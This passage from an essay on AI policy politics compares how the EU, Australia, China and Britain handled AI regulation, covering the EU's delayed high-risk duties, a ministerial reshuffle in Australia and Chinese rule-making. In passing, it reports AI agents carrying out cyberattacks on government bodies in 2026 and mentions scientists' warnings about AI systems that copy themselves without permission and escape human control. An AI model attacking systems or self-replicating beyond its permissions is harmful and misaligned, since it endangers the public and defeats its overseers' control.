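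Parliament backed the delay by an overwhelming majority in March 2026, so the EPP didn't need the far right this time. The final amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, which gave the center-left a reason to support it. The new dates for high-risk systems are December 2027 and August 2028, instead of August 2026 and August 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

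The amendment left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. France, Germany and Italy had fought those duties in 2023, but the duties had applied since August 2025 and bound only a few companies. The high-risk duties had been much less contested in 2023, but they affected banks, hospitals, manufacturers and employers across the continent, so many more companies had a reason to object as the deadline approached.

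### Did Australia drop its guardrails because it dropped a minister?

Ed Husic, Australia's industry and science minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024. Developers and deployers would have had to test their systems, keep records, allow for human oversight and tell people when AI was making decisions about them. The proposal would also have covered the most capable general-purpose models, on the grounds that nobody could foresee all their uses. Husic asked for comments on three ways to make the guardrails law: changing existing laws one by one, passing a framework that existing regulators would apply, or writing a separate AI act.

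Labor was reelected in a landslide in May 2025, and Husic lost his job within days. Labor's members of parliament belong to organized factions, which share out ministerial posts according to their size and state. The prime minister then decides who gets which post. Husic belonged to the Right faction in New South Wales, which had more posts than its numbers justified. The Right in Victoria, led by the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, claimed another post. Husic called Marles a "factional assassin" on television.

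Tim Ayres, a member of Labor's Left and former manufacturing workers' union official, took over Husic's portfolio. In December 2025 he released a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and regulators, with no mandatory guardrails or separate AI act. It included about A$30 million for an AI safety institute.

Public accounts of the bargaining that removed Husic describe factional numbers and loyalty. They give no sign that the factions wanted to stop the guardrails, although the order of events might suggest it. Mark Dreyfus, the attorney general, who had nothing to do with the guardrails, lost his post in the same reshuffle.

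Husic's removal could still have caused the change unintentionally, since a proposal without a determined minister is often dropped. The evidence for this is mixed. The government introduced no bill in the eight months between his publishing the proposal and losing his job, although an election took up part of that time. He hadn't persuaded his colleagues to choose among the three options, and he would have needed the cabinet's approval even if he had kept his job.

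Other pressures grew after Husic left the cabinet. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, wanted to raise productivity and keep regulation light. Husic, by then a backbencher, argued for an AI act that month, so he probably would have resisted this pressure in cabinet, but a treasurer usually has more influence than an industry minister.

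His removal most likely made an already doubtful proposal easier to abandon. Parliament wasn't the obstacle, because Labor and the Greens together had 39 of the 76 Senate seats. Cabinet records might show whether his removal mattered, but Australia normally keeps them closed for 20 years.

Events have since tested the claim that existing law is enough. Breese reports that AI agents made by American companies carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in several countries, including Australia, in 2026. James Arnott, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that under British law, which is similar to Australia's, an AI agent apparently can't be liable for fraud. A court might still hold the developer responsible under some other law, but only after the damage was done.

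### What can outsiders know about China?

Chinese officials disagree over AI partly because they have different jobs, though ministers don't attack each other in interviews and the legislature doesn't defeat the government's bills. The Cyberspace Administration polices what people can read and say online, so its officials worry about chatbots that produce forbidden political content. The industry ministry and the main planning agency are responsible for economic growth. The science ministry deals with research ethics, and the police with fraud and public order.

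The best evidence of these differences comes from comparing the draft and final rules for generative AI. The draft, which China's Cyberspace Administration published in April 2023, would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final version, issued in July, required them only to take effective measures to improve that accuracy. It also exempted systems that companies hadn't offered to the public, which protected research, and added language about encouraging innovation. The Cyberspace Administration had written the draft alone, but six other bodies, including the planning agency and the industry and science ministries, joined it in issuing the final rules.

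It is reasonable to infer that economic officials or companies pushed for softer rules, but outsiders can't tell who insisted on which change. The Cyberspace Administration also asked for public comments, and it may have accepted that its draft was impossible to follow. An agency can also deliberately publish a stricter draft than it expects to adopt, to leave room for negotiation.

China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. By then, two groups of legal scholars had published competing drafts. One, led by a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would have required permits for a listed set of risky AI uses, while the other was friendlier to industry. The State Council may have left the law out because ministries couldn't agree, because leaders preferred narrow rules they could change quickly,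 or because DeepSeek's success in early 2025 had made officials more reluctant to hinder companies.

Scientists in China have more room to speak. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, joined Western researchers in Beijing to call for red lines against AI systems that copy themselves without permission or help build weapons of mass destruction. Some of that concern has reached official documents. That September, a government standards committee published a safety framework that mentioned the danger of humans losing control of AI.

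In August 2025, China's State Council set a target of getting AI agents and devices to more than 70 percent of relevant users by 2027. China's leaders evidently want both rapid adoption and some protection from disaster. The documents don't show which goal the leaders would choose if they had to, and scientists who thought the government was being reckless might not be free to tell foreigners.

The views of Chinese companies are the hardest to see. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but Chinese companies have good reasons to sign what officials want. Their buying decisions are better evidence of their views. Several tried to buy Nvidia chips when Chinese regulators were discouraging such purchases, so their interests differed from the government's on at least that question. Outsiders can find some of China's disagreements,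 but they can't count factions or measure their strength as they can in Congress.

### Four explanations compared

The table compares the conditions in each place with what its government did.

| | Who could block a law | Home-grown developers | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Almost nobody outside the government | Google DeepMind, owned by an American company | No frontier AI law |
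| European Union | Parliament, or four large enough countries | Mistral, much smaller than its American rivals | A broad law, with some duties delayed |
| Australia (to December 2025) | The Senate, where Labor and the Greens had a majority | No frontier developer | A plan that relied on existing laws |
| China | The Communist Party's leaders | DeepSeek, Alibaba and others | Binding rules on particular uses, no general AI law |

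The EU acted first and Britain last, even though Britain's system has fewer obstacles to passing laws, which suggests that obstacles in parliament weren't the main problem. The EU started early, when fewer companies had something to lose, and by the time opposition had grown, the European Parliament wouldn't accept a law without rules for general-purpose models. Once the law existed, the same obstacles helped protect it, because critics needed a majority of governments and of the European Parliament to change it. In Britain, Labour waited, and with so few obstacles in the system, the prime minister's hesitation was enough to stop the bill.

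Individual ministers seem to matter less than Husic's story suggests. In Britain, Kyle, Kendall and Narayan were all in charge of AI policy under two prime ministers, and none produced a bill. They faced the same pressures, above all dependence on American companies and on Trump's goodwill. Ministers did shape the details. Kyle's wish to include copyright probably caused delay, and Burnham split up the technology department, which left several people responsible for one subject.

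National industry is a popular explanation for why governments resist strict AI rules, but it is hard to test. France resisted them because it had an AI company to protect, while Britain did so because it relied on foreign companies and feared losing access. Having a domestic champion therefore can't be the whole reason. The stronger version of the argument is that governments avoid rules when they can already see the harm those rules would do. For Le Maire that was harm to Mistral, and for Reynolds it is a model that Britain can't use.

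China doesn't fit even that version very well. It has more leading developers than the other three combined, but it was among the first countries to require companies to register chatbots and control the chatbots' output. Its leaders were willing to burden companies because they thought political speech was an immediate danger. They have been slower to impose binding rules against the loss of control over AI that Yao and Zhang warned about, and there they have behaved much like Reynolds.
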